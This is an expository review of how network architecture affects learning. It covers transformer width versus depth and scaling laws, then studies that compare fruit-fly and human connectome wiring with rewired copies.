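A transformer's width $w$ is the length of the vector it keeps for each position. With $d$ layers, the standard design has about $12dw^2$ parameters, so a model can trade depth for width without changing size. Kaplan and colleagues found that the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss. One model they compared had 48 layers of width 1,600, with 1.47 billion parameters, and another had 6 layers of width 4,288, with 1.32 billion. After a correction for the difference in size, the two models' losses were within 3% of each other. The number of attention heads also had little effect.

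A 3% increase in loss is more important than it sounds, because loss also responds only weakly to size. By the formula above, removing about a third of the parameters should raise the loss by the same amount. Shape therefore has a small effect compared with that of varying size a million-fold, as the study did, but a poor shape can still waste a good part of a training budget.

The result also depends on what counts as size. A model with 2 layers of width 128 has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding table, which covers 50,257 tokens. When Kaplan and colleagues counted the embedding parameters, the number of layers seemed to matter a great deal. When they left them out, models of different depths followed a single trend, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width.

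### A shallow minimum

A simple model shows how shape could matter so little over a wide range and a lot outside it. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) supposes that limited width and limited depth each add a term of their own to the loss. In the simplest case,

$$L=E+\frac{A_w}{w}+\frac{A_d}{d},$$

where $E$ covers everything else, including the limits of the training data. If the number of parameters is fixed, a deeper model has to be narrower, so one term rises as the other falls. Making a model 2% deeper costs about as many parameters as making it 1% wider. At the best shape, the width term is therefore twice the depth term.

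Suppose the total loss at the best shape is 3, of which width accounts for 0.2 and depth for 0.1. Doubling the depth and dividing the width by $\sqrt2$ keeps the size the same. The width term rises to 0.283 and the depth term falls to 0.05, so the total loss rises by only about 1%, even though the ratio of width to depth changes almost threefold. Multiplying the depth by eight at the same size raises the loss by about 9%. The numbers are invented, but with any pair of terms like these, the loss changes little near the best shape and rises steeply far from it.

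*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that losses from two families of language models, Chinchilla and Farseer, match what the two terms predict at the best shape. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also fits the Chinchilla losses with separate terms for width, depth and data. This support is weaker than it looks because most models in earlier scaling studies lie close to a single line of width against depth, so the effects of width and depth on their losses can't easily be separated.

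### Deeper or wider?

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, varied width and depth separately to get around this problem. They trained 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The models covered 11 widths, from 256 to 3,072, and 18 depths, from 3 to 80 layers.

For a given number of arithmetic operations, the deeper models reached a lower loss and did better on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among the models with about a billion parameters, accuracy was higher with 18 layers than with 8, and higher still with 36, at about the same amount of computation. For a given number of processor hours, however, the wider models did better. McLeish and colleagues think this is probably due to their training setup, which split each layer across several processors but did not give different layers to different processors. Another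 setup could favour depth by both measures.

In the same data, the fitted scaling law depends heavily on which models are included. Scaling laws are used to choose a model's size for a given amount of training computation. The best number of parameters grew as the 0.46th power of computation or as the 0.80th, depending on which checkpoints McLeish and colleagues included. With a hundred times the computation, the best model would be 8 times larger under the first exponent and 40 times larger under the second. Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponent at 0.73, and the Chinchilla study of 2022 put it at about 0.5. Later work traced most of the difference between those two estimates to whether the parameter count includes embeddings.

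Researchers have not yet agreed on how the best depth changes as models grow. If the loss has the two terms above, the best ratio of width to depth stays constant, so a model three times as wide should also be three times as deep. According to McLeish and colleagues, Levine and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best depth for large models grows only with the logarithm of the width. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) also proposes a logarithmic rule, under which extra layers stop helping at about 15 layers for width 512 and about 18 for width 1,536. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) derives a different rule in a simplified model, where the best depth is a power of the width, with an exponent that depends on the data. In that model, adding only width or only depth eventually stops helping because the other becomes the bottleneck.

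There is little direct evidence for the rule in *The Depth Delusion*. At width 512, a model with 24 layers had a loss 0.033 higher than one with 16, despite having 25% more parameters. But with 32 layers, the loss fell again, almost to the level of the 16-layer model. The formula's typical error across the 30 models in the study is 0.113, more than three times the difference it is supposed to explain. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed shifts the loss by about 0.02.

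In practice, large language models are closer to the logarithmic rule. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), most have 40 to 80 layers, and designers make them larger mainly by adding width. They may choose width as much for convenience as for lower loss, since wide layers are easier to split across processors.

Shape can also affect performance in ways that loss doesn't show. According to McLeish and colleagues, Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that shape hardly affected the loss in pretraining, the initial training on general text, but strongly affected performance after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Greater depth doesn't always help, though. Petty and colleagues found that its benefits diminish in transformers with fewer than 400 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues found tasks on which shallower transformers beat deeper ones of the same size.

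The best shape depends on the kind of data too. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026), width was consistently a better use of parameters than depth, and two of the designs forecast well with a depth of 1. In *LLaTTE* (2026), which describes a system that recommends advertisements, extra layers helped only once the width reached about 256. Eight layers of width 256 worked best, while two layers of width 1,024 did worse than eight layers of width 128.

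### Comparing transformers with recurrent networks

The models of different shapes that Kaplan and colleagues compared were all transformers, so they all used attention to connect positions in the text. They also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the same text. An LSTM has to carry everything it has read forward in a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer can directly access any earlier token in its context, which was 1,024 tokens long here.

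With the same number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as the transformers did. They fell behind on later tokens, which have more earlier text to draw on, as one would expect from the difference in connection patterns. At a fixed size, changing how information travels between positions had an effect that changing the ratio of width to depth did not have.

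The finding that shape has a weak effect thus applies to designs that already train well. The transformers had skip connections and normalisation, and Kaplan and colleagues tuned the learning rate, using lower rates for larger models. Without such measures, shape can determine whether a network trains well, as it did for the plain 56-layer image networks of He and colleagues. Even with skip connections, a language model can have too many layers.

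This also limits what one can conclude from the scaling law. If Kaplan and colleagues had included deep networks without skip connections, $N$ would have predicted the loss much less well, because some of the largest networks would have been among the worst. Parameter count is a good guide to loss once the connection pattern, starting weights and optimiser make extra parameters useful. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that depth in particular might matter little among networks built this way because a deep transformer may behave like a collection of shallower ones whose outputs it combines.

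### Separating weights from computation

In an ordinary transformer, every token uses all the weights in the layers. The number of parameters, $N$, therefore largely determines the amount of computation, which is about $2N$ operations to process a token and $6N$ to train on it. Two designs change this relationship, one by using fewer operations per parameter and the other by using more.

A mixture-of-experts model has many more weights than it uses on any one token. It replaces the single small fully connected network in an ordinary layer with many such networks, called experts, and a small trained router sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts with 10 million weights each and the router picks two, the layer uses only 20 million of its 640 million expert weights on a given token. Like attention, the router makes the connection pattern depend on the input.

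The name AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base indicates 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. By the $6N$ rule, training takes about 18 billion operations per token, whereas an ordinary transformer with 80 billion parameters would take 480 billion. Any comparison of size between such a model and an ordinary one must therefore specify whether size means the weights the model stores or the weights it uses for each token.

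Small-scale comparisons may also understate the value of a design. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some improvements do little or even hurt performance in small training runs but help more as computation grows. Davidson's example, mixture-of-experts, uses made-up numbers, so it illustrates the trend without measuring it.

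A looped transformer uses the same weights several times. For example, a model that runs through its 12 layers four times performs 48 layers of computation with the weights of 12. Kaplan and colleagues tested several versions of this design and found that looped models did slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than ordinary ones that used the same amount of computation.

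The looped model does better than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. Its only advantage is the extra computation, so running the same weights again does help. When both models use the same amount of computation, the ordinary model does slightly better because it has more distinct weights. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only the average loss on text. Looping may help more on problems that require many dependent steps, such as tracking the order of shuffled cups, because a looped model can add steps for longer inputs without adding weights.

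### How much progress comes from architecture?

Language models differ from one generation to the next in more than size and shape. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues analysed 92 openly available models and note that smaller ones sometimes outperform larger ones because of better-chosen data or different architectures.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes. They took a published recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations with up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of better recipes.

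The recipes include the optimiser, the starting weights and the learning rate as well as the architecture, so 3.7 does not measure the effect of architecture alone. However, $10^{19}$ operations is a small training run. If some architectural changes help mainly at large scale, as Davidson suggests, the experiment would understate their contribution.

Recent figures from OpenAI show how fast the loss can fall when everything changes at once. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which come from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.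 A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

Some of the change could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen code to test on.

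Even if the acceleration is real, the curve plots loss against time, so it cannot show whether the cause was larger models, better data, a better optimiser or a new architecture. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would at least show how much of the fall came from larger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI fixed earlier pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then caught up on computation it had not been able to use. This hypothesis fits the dates, but it leaves open whether any of the accumulated research concerned the models' shape or connections.

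## Does brain wiring outperform rewired copies of itself?

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. To make a detailed one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace the neurons and the synapses between them. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) gives the sizes of two such maps. FlyWire, which covers a female fruit fly's brain, has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. MaleCNS, which covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, has 166,700 neurons.

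The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion. An animal with more neurons is not always more intelligent, since an African elephant has about three times as many as a human, nearly all of them in the cerebellum. Species also differ in wiring, body and behaviour, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

A cleaner test compares a single brain's wiring with rewired copies of it. Degree-preserving rewiring repeatedly replaces two randomly chosen connections, from neuron A to B and from C to D, with connections from A to D and from C to B. After enough swaps, hardly any original connections are left, but the copy has as many neurons and connections as the original, and each neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before. If the original reliably learns better than such copies under the same conditions, the reason must be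 which neurons connect to which.

These copies keep each neuron's number of inputs, so comparing a brain with them cannot show whether that number is a good one. The number varies widely between cell types. In the cerebellum, granule cells receive about 100,000 times fewer inputs than the Purkinje cells they connect to. In *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017) calculated how the number of inputs affects the dimension of a group of neurons' activity, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activity can vary. A higher dimension makes it easier for later neurons to learn different responses to similar inputs. For granule cells, and for the Kenyon cells in the fly's centre for learning smells, the dimension is highest at about the number of inputs that anatomists observe. However, dense wiring is better if the input synapses learn from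 a supervising signal. Gradient descent trains input weights in this way, so the best number of connections in a brain may not be the best in an artificial network.

### Addition and language on a fly's wiring

Cho and colleagues built a recurrent network with the wiring of MaleCNS, which has about 25.6 million connections between its 166,700 neurons. They used the synapse counts only to decide which neurons to connect. Each connection started with a random weight, and training changed only these weights. The rewired copies had the same inputs, outputs and training budget, but shared only about 0.6% of their connections with the original.

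In one task, the network added two whole numbers whose sum was at most 100. It trained on 3,584 of the 5,151 possible problems and was tested on 792 others. With the real wiring, it solved an average of 92.77% of the test problems over four runs. With three rewired copies, the average was 67.93% over eight runs. The worst run with the real wiring reached 78.79%, still above the rewired copies' average.

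The other task used a vocabulary of 100 words. The network learned to describe scenes, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another, from signals it received through the neurons that carry sensations from the fly's legs. For the test, Cho and colleagues paired each scene with one in which the same two events happened in the opposite order. The network succeeded only if it assigned both correct pairings of scene and description a higher probability than both wrong ones. If the four probabilities were in random order, it would succeed one time in six.

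The real wiring scored 61.59% on this test and the rewired copies 44.17%, averaged over four ways of attaching the word inputs and outputs. The attachment matters because, unlike in a fully connected network, inputs are not interchangeable in a fixed sparse wiring. For one of the four, Cho and colleagues trained 20 copies, which scored between 36.98% and 58.85%, while the real wiring scored 71.35%.

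The experiment doesn't show which feature of the wiring helps. About 30% of the real connections are paired with one running the opposite way, compared with about 0.5% in the copies. Such two-unit loops helped in Talpir and Schneidman's four-unit networks. Copies that kept the two-way connections might do as well as the original, but Cho and colleagues did not test any.

### A dense network with the same number of weights

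Cho and colleagues also trained a fully connected recurrent network of 5,058 units on the language task. It had about 25.6 million weights (5,058²), roughly as many as the fly network, but only one thirty-third as many units. It scored 8.72%.

A rewired copy scores 35 points more than the dense network, and the real wiring adds another 17. These differences may not show that having many sparsely connected units matters more than the fly's particular wiring, because the dense network probably failed to train properly. Its score of 8.72% is below the one-in-six chance level. A network that ignores the scene gives a description the same probability for every scene, so it can never pass the test. A score near zero therefore suggests that the network made little use of its sensory input.

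The dense network's poor result may be due to its settings. It used the same learning rate and training budget as the fly network, without tuning of its own. It also received each of the 24 kinds of leg signal through a single unit, whereas 2,837 neurons carried them in the fly network. Even with better training, the comparison could not separate the effect of the number of units from that of the density of connections, because the two networks differ in both.

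*Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks* (2025) reports that, with equal numbers of weights, large sparse recurrent networks learned handwritten digits better than smaller dense ones when training was short. Sparsity also sped up learning in networks of the same size. With 20,000 ReLU units, a network with a tenth of the possible connections reached 90.3% accuracy after one pass through the data, compared with 77.5% for a fully connected one, but they were level after about 80 passes. Sparse connections did not help large networks when the units used tanh instead of ReLU. The networks of Cho and colleagues use tanh, so this benefit of sparsity probably does not explain their result.

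### Walking

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built a network from the FlyWire map to control a simulated fly's body. The network first imitated an existing controller and then learned by trial and error. On sharp turns, its heading was off by 8.29° on average, compared with 13.55° for a degree-preserving rewired copy and 13.90° for a fully connected network with more parameters. A random graph that matched only the numbers of neurons and connections was off by 125.36°.

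The comparison with the degree-preserving copy was not quite fair, because the real wiring had connection strengths based on synapse counts, while every connection in the copy had a strength of 1. When Jin and colleagues set the real wiring's strengths to 1 too, its error on sharp turns rose to 11.00°, so about half of its advantage came from the strengths. On slow, straight walks, the strengths made almost no difference. With every strength set to 1, the real wiring was off by 4.91° and the copy by 7.84°.

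A network can produce good walking for reasons other than its wiring. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, cite a study in which a roundworm's connectome, with trained connections to the body, made a simulated fly walk realistically. They therefore trained nothing. They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with about 10,000 neurons per circuit and synapse counts as fixed weights, and compared each circuit with 30 rewired copies. Some copies kept only the number of connections. Others also kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, and the number of connections between groups of related neurons. For every network, Guan and colleagues tried the same 132 combinations of three overall settings and used the best one.

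Many rewired copies produced a stronger rhythm than the real wiring, but none coordinated opposing muscles as well. Bending and straightening a joint requires two groups of motor neurons to take turns. The coordination score is the negative of the correlation between the two groups' activity, averaged over 20 pairs of muscle groups, so perfect alternation scores 1. A pair with too little activity counts as 0. The two real circuits scored 0.31 and 0.17, while their best copies scored 0.14 and 0.08.

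Guan and colleagues also found which connections were responsible. In the real circuits, a neuron that excites one muscle's motor neurons tends to inhibit those of the opposing muscle through an intermediate neuron. The researchers moved about a quarter of the motor neurons' input to the opposing group, while changing each motor neuron's total excitation and inhibition by only a few per cent. The score fell below zero, so opposing muscles now tended to contract together. Similar swaps within each group left about 80 to 90% of the coordination intact. This is stronger evidence that wiring matters than a difference in scores alone, because it links the difference to a particular arrangement of connections.

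### What a rewired copy should keep

A rewired copy can outperform the real wiring by using connection lengths that would be impractical for an animal. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares the fly's visual wiring with four kinds of randomised copies. Copies that ignored connection length were more accurate than the real wiring, as were copies that kept the total length but changed how it was distributed. Copies that kept both the total length and its distribution were slightly less accurate than the real wiring. The real wiring may therefore be good for its connection lengths without being the best possible.

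Rewiring can also create shortcuts. In Cho and colleagues' network, an output neuron is on average 2.55 connections from the nearest sensory neuron with the real wiring, but only 1.38 in the rewired copies. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) tests whether real wiring is a better starting point for simulated evolution than randomised wiring, and finds that the answer depends on how the randomisation handles the boundary between sensory and motor neurons.

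If connections have different strengths, rewiring changes both which neurons or regions connect and which connection gets which strength. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, separated these effects in human connectomes, which come from brain scans and show connections between 83 or 90 regions rather than individual neurons. They kept these connections fixed and trained only an output layer (reservoir computing) to reproduce a signal that depends nonlinearly on recent inputs.

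Let $s$ be the real connectome's score, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores. The usual measure of the connectome's advantage is $(s-\mu)/\sigma$. Bertamini and colleagues also kept the real wiring but reassigned the strengths by the same rule as in the copies. If $\bar s$ is the average score over many such reassignments, then

$$\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}=\underbrace{\frac{\bar s-\mu}{\sigma}}_{\text{wiring}}+\underbrace{\frac{s-\bar s}{\sigma}}_{\text{placement of strengths}}.$$

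For 200 adults, brain networks had an advantage of 0.98 over rewired copies that kept each node's number of connections. Wiring contributed 0.70 of this advantage, and the placement of connection strengths contributed 0.28. With two other rules for assigning strengths in the copies, placement accounted for 56% and 75% of the advantage.

In 524 newborns, the wiring term averaged 2.28 and hardly depended on the length of the pregnancy, which ranged from 23 to 42 weeks. The adult and newborn maps come from different methods, so the two groups' numbers are not directly comparable.

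This advantage did not require a brain's wiring, however. Bertamini and colleagues built small-world graphs, which are rings with some links moved at random, like the best of the randomly wired image networks. These graphs have tight local clusters but also short paths between distant nodes. With the same number of nodes and links and the same connection strengths as the newborn connectomes, they had a wiring term 0.89 higher in the comparison with degree-preserving copies. The two were about equal when the copies also kept the total strength of connections at each node. The advantage disappeared when the researchers moved so many links that the graph lost its small-world structure.

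The size of the wiring effect also depends on how the output layer is trained. In five newborns, a stronger penalty on large output weights reduced the wiring term in the degree-preserving comparison from 2.38 to 0.10. The term fell much less in the comparison with the stricter copies.

### Starting weights

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how starting weights can create an apparent advantage for brain wiring. The experiments use flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Many connections share parameters, so training adjusts only 734 parameters in the network, plus an output layer that estimates the direction of a moving edge.

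In the first comparison, the real wiring and a random graph both started from parameters already fitted to the real wiring. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random graph. When both started from the same random parameters, the random graph's loss was 0.002 lower. With a degree-preserving copy in place of the random graph, the difference was 0.0003.

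These results explain the original advantage, but they are weak evidence that wiring makes no difference. Dhiman stopped training after 5 or 10 steps, when the loss was still about 0.52. If the loss averages the squared errors in the two coordinates of the direction, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, so these networks had probably learned very little. The degree-preserving copies also kept most of the original wiring, because each was made with 250,000 swaps, which can move at most 500,000 of the 1.5 million connections.

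### Three ways of tuning

A connectome-based model needs settings that the wiring map does not provide, such as how easily each type of cell fires. Modellers often adjust these until the model with the real wiring works, and then use the same settings for the rewired copies. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compares this shared tuning with two alternatives. Separate tuning finds the best settings for each wiring. Data-limited tuning does the same but allows only settings that agree with independent measurements.

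Shared tuning can make the real wiring look better when it isn't. Suppose the real wiring scores 0.9 at one model setting and 0.6 at another, while the copy scores 0.6 and 0.9. A modeller who keeps only settings at which the real wiring scores at least 0.8 will keep only the first, where the real wiring appears better by 0.3. With separate tuning, both score 0.9. Liu measured this bias by labelling one shuffled wiring as real and comparing it with other shuffled wirings. In all six families of shuffled wirings, shared tuning on average favoured the one labelled as real.

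The table gives the real wiring's lead over the altered wiring for three claims about fly circuits:

| Claim about the real wiring | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Data-limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improve learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The Kenyon cells' output connections improve learning | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| The compass circuit's wiring helps it remember a direction | +0.72 | about +0.6 | no suitable data |

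The first two rows are about the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment. The model learned 60 smells one after another, and the score is the share of them it retained at the end.

The second claim reverses because of one type of Kenyon cell, the α′β′ cells. In the model, their output connections are less useful for learning than average, so the real wiring has an advantage only when few of the active cells are α′β′. These cells make up 17.7% of Kenyon cells and fire more easily than the others, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. But the model learned best when their share was low, so tuning it until it worked selected unrealistic settings. Separate tuning also allowed those settings, so it did not solve the problem.

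In recordings from flies, about 44% of active Kenyon cells were α′β′ cells. With shares near this value, the model with the real wiring learned well at only 1 of 120 settings, while a version with shuffled cell identities learned well at 34% of them. Real flies learn smells with this wiring, so Liu attributes the result to a fault in the model rather than the wiring.

Retraining a copy does not always remove the bias from borrowed parameters. Liu rotated the wiring of flyvis by 180 degrees. The rotated network can do almost as well as the original, because with the same parameters it performs the same computation on a rotated video. Yet in all 50 trained versions of flyvis, parameters from the real wiring worked worse on the rotated wiring than on wiring with scrambled spatial connections. In the five versions that Liu retrained for 20,000 steps, the rotated wiring still performed worst.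 Copies that start from parameters fitted to the real wiring can therefore look bad even after many more steps than the few Dhiman tested.

### The fly's compass

The fly tracks its heading with a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. Liu tested 400 combinations of six settings. With the real wiring, the bump persisted in darkness at 42% of them, but it persisted at none with either of two kinds of rewired circuit.

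The results differ for trained networks. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, trained compass networks to remember a direction. After 40 steps, the error was about 1° with the real wiring, 4 to 9° with a quarter of the wiring shuffled, and 1 to 5° with thorough shuffling. After 200 steps, the error was 4 to 18° with the real wiring and 4 to 9° with thorough shuffling. These figures exclude two of the six real-wiring runs, which did not learn at all. Yad and Nabila also summarise an earlier, unpublished study in which the real wiring remembered directions better than 24 of 30 degree-preserving copies. A result at least that good would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

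Training can probably make up for much of the damage from rewiring. Liu adjusted only six overall settings, whereas Yad and Nabila trained the input and output weights and a gain for each neuron or cell type. The shuffled networks also worked differently, storing directions on a distorted loop instead of a round ring. The real wiring may therefore provide a solution that needs little tuning, even if training can produce another.

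The studies' results on turning also differ. In the earlier study, all 30 degree-preserving copies tracked turns better than the real wiring, but Liu found that the real wiring did better. The earlier study sent the same turning signal to all the neurons that shift the bump, while Liu sent opposite signals to the left and right neurons. The real circuit uses separate left and right sides to shift the bump, so the uniform signal may have put it at a disadvantage.

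### Where the studies conflict

The comparisons used different controls, which explains many of the differences between their results:

| Circuit and task | What the researchers adjusted | Separate tuning for each wiring | Was the real wiring better than degree-preserving copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly nervous system, addition and language | 25.6 million weights | No | Yes |
| Fly brain, walking | Shared rules and values for each neuron | No | Yes, but less so with equal strengths |
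| Fly leg circuits, rhythm and coordination | Three overall settings | Yes | For coordination, but not for rhythm |
| Fly vision, moving edges | 734 shared parameters | No | No difference after 5 or 10 steps |
| Kenyon cell outputs, learning smells | Seven overall settings | Tested with and without | Depends on the allowed settings |
| Fly compass, few settings | Six overall settings | Tested with and without | Yes |
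| Fly compass, trained networks | Gains, inputs and outputs | No | Not established |
| Human brain regions, reproducing a signal | Output layer only | No | Yes, but small-world graphs do as well |

All these networks had some training or tuning, but "no" in the third column means the researchers did not choose the learning rate or other general settings separately for each wiring.

Cho and colleagues and Dhiman both trained from random starting weights, but only Cho and colleagues found an advantage for the real wiring. These results would contradict each other only if both studies had fully trained the same circuit. One study trained 25.6 million weights until the networks had learned their tasks, while the other trained 734 parameters for at most ten steps. The result of Cho and colleagues would be more convincing if they had tuned the training settings for each wiring, because the settings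 they used may have suited the real one better.

Bertamini and colleagues challenge the stronger claim that a brain's exact wiring is special. Cho and colleagues gave all connections random starting weights, so the placement of synapse strengths cannot explain their result, but a general feature of the wiring, such as clusters or two-way connections, could. General features were not enough for coordinating leg muscles, because that task depends on which motor neurons are excited and which are inhibited.

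### What a connectome leaves out

Even a perfect map of a circuit's connections, called a connectome, would not be enough to determine what the circuit computes. For example, a threshold unit with two inputs can compute AND or OR with the same connections, depending on its threshold. A connectome also doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts, how quickly cells respond, or how fast synapses change during learning.

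Modellers have to assume values for these properties, and their assumptions sometimes conflict. Neurons that release glutamate excite their targets in Jin and colleagues' walking network but inhibit them in Guan and colleagues' leg circuits. The effect depends on the receiving cell's receptors, which the map does not show. Liu points to another example in flyvis, where two groups of trained models have the same wiring and nearly the same error, yet one type of cell prefers opposite directions of motion in the two groups.

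The wiring map also contains errors. Yad and Nabila compared two versions of one fly's compass wiring that differed only in the software used to detect synapses. The two versions differed about 80% as much as the wiring of the two most similar flies did. Such differences matter in their trained networks, where changing every weight by just 1% raised the error from at most 2° to between 10° and 28°. Parameters trained on one fly's wiring gave errors close to 90° on another's, no better than guessing.

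Measuring activity in the same neurons can supply some of the missing information. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used recordings from mouse visual cortex to set a recurrent network's starting weights. This improved its learning of three decision tasks more than adding the neurons' real positions did. Reassigning the starting weights among neurons made no significant difference, but replacing them with random draws from the same range of values reduced performance. The useful information was therefore in the pattern of the weights, regardless of which neuron had which place in it.
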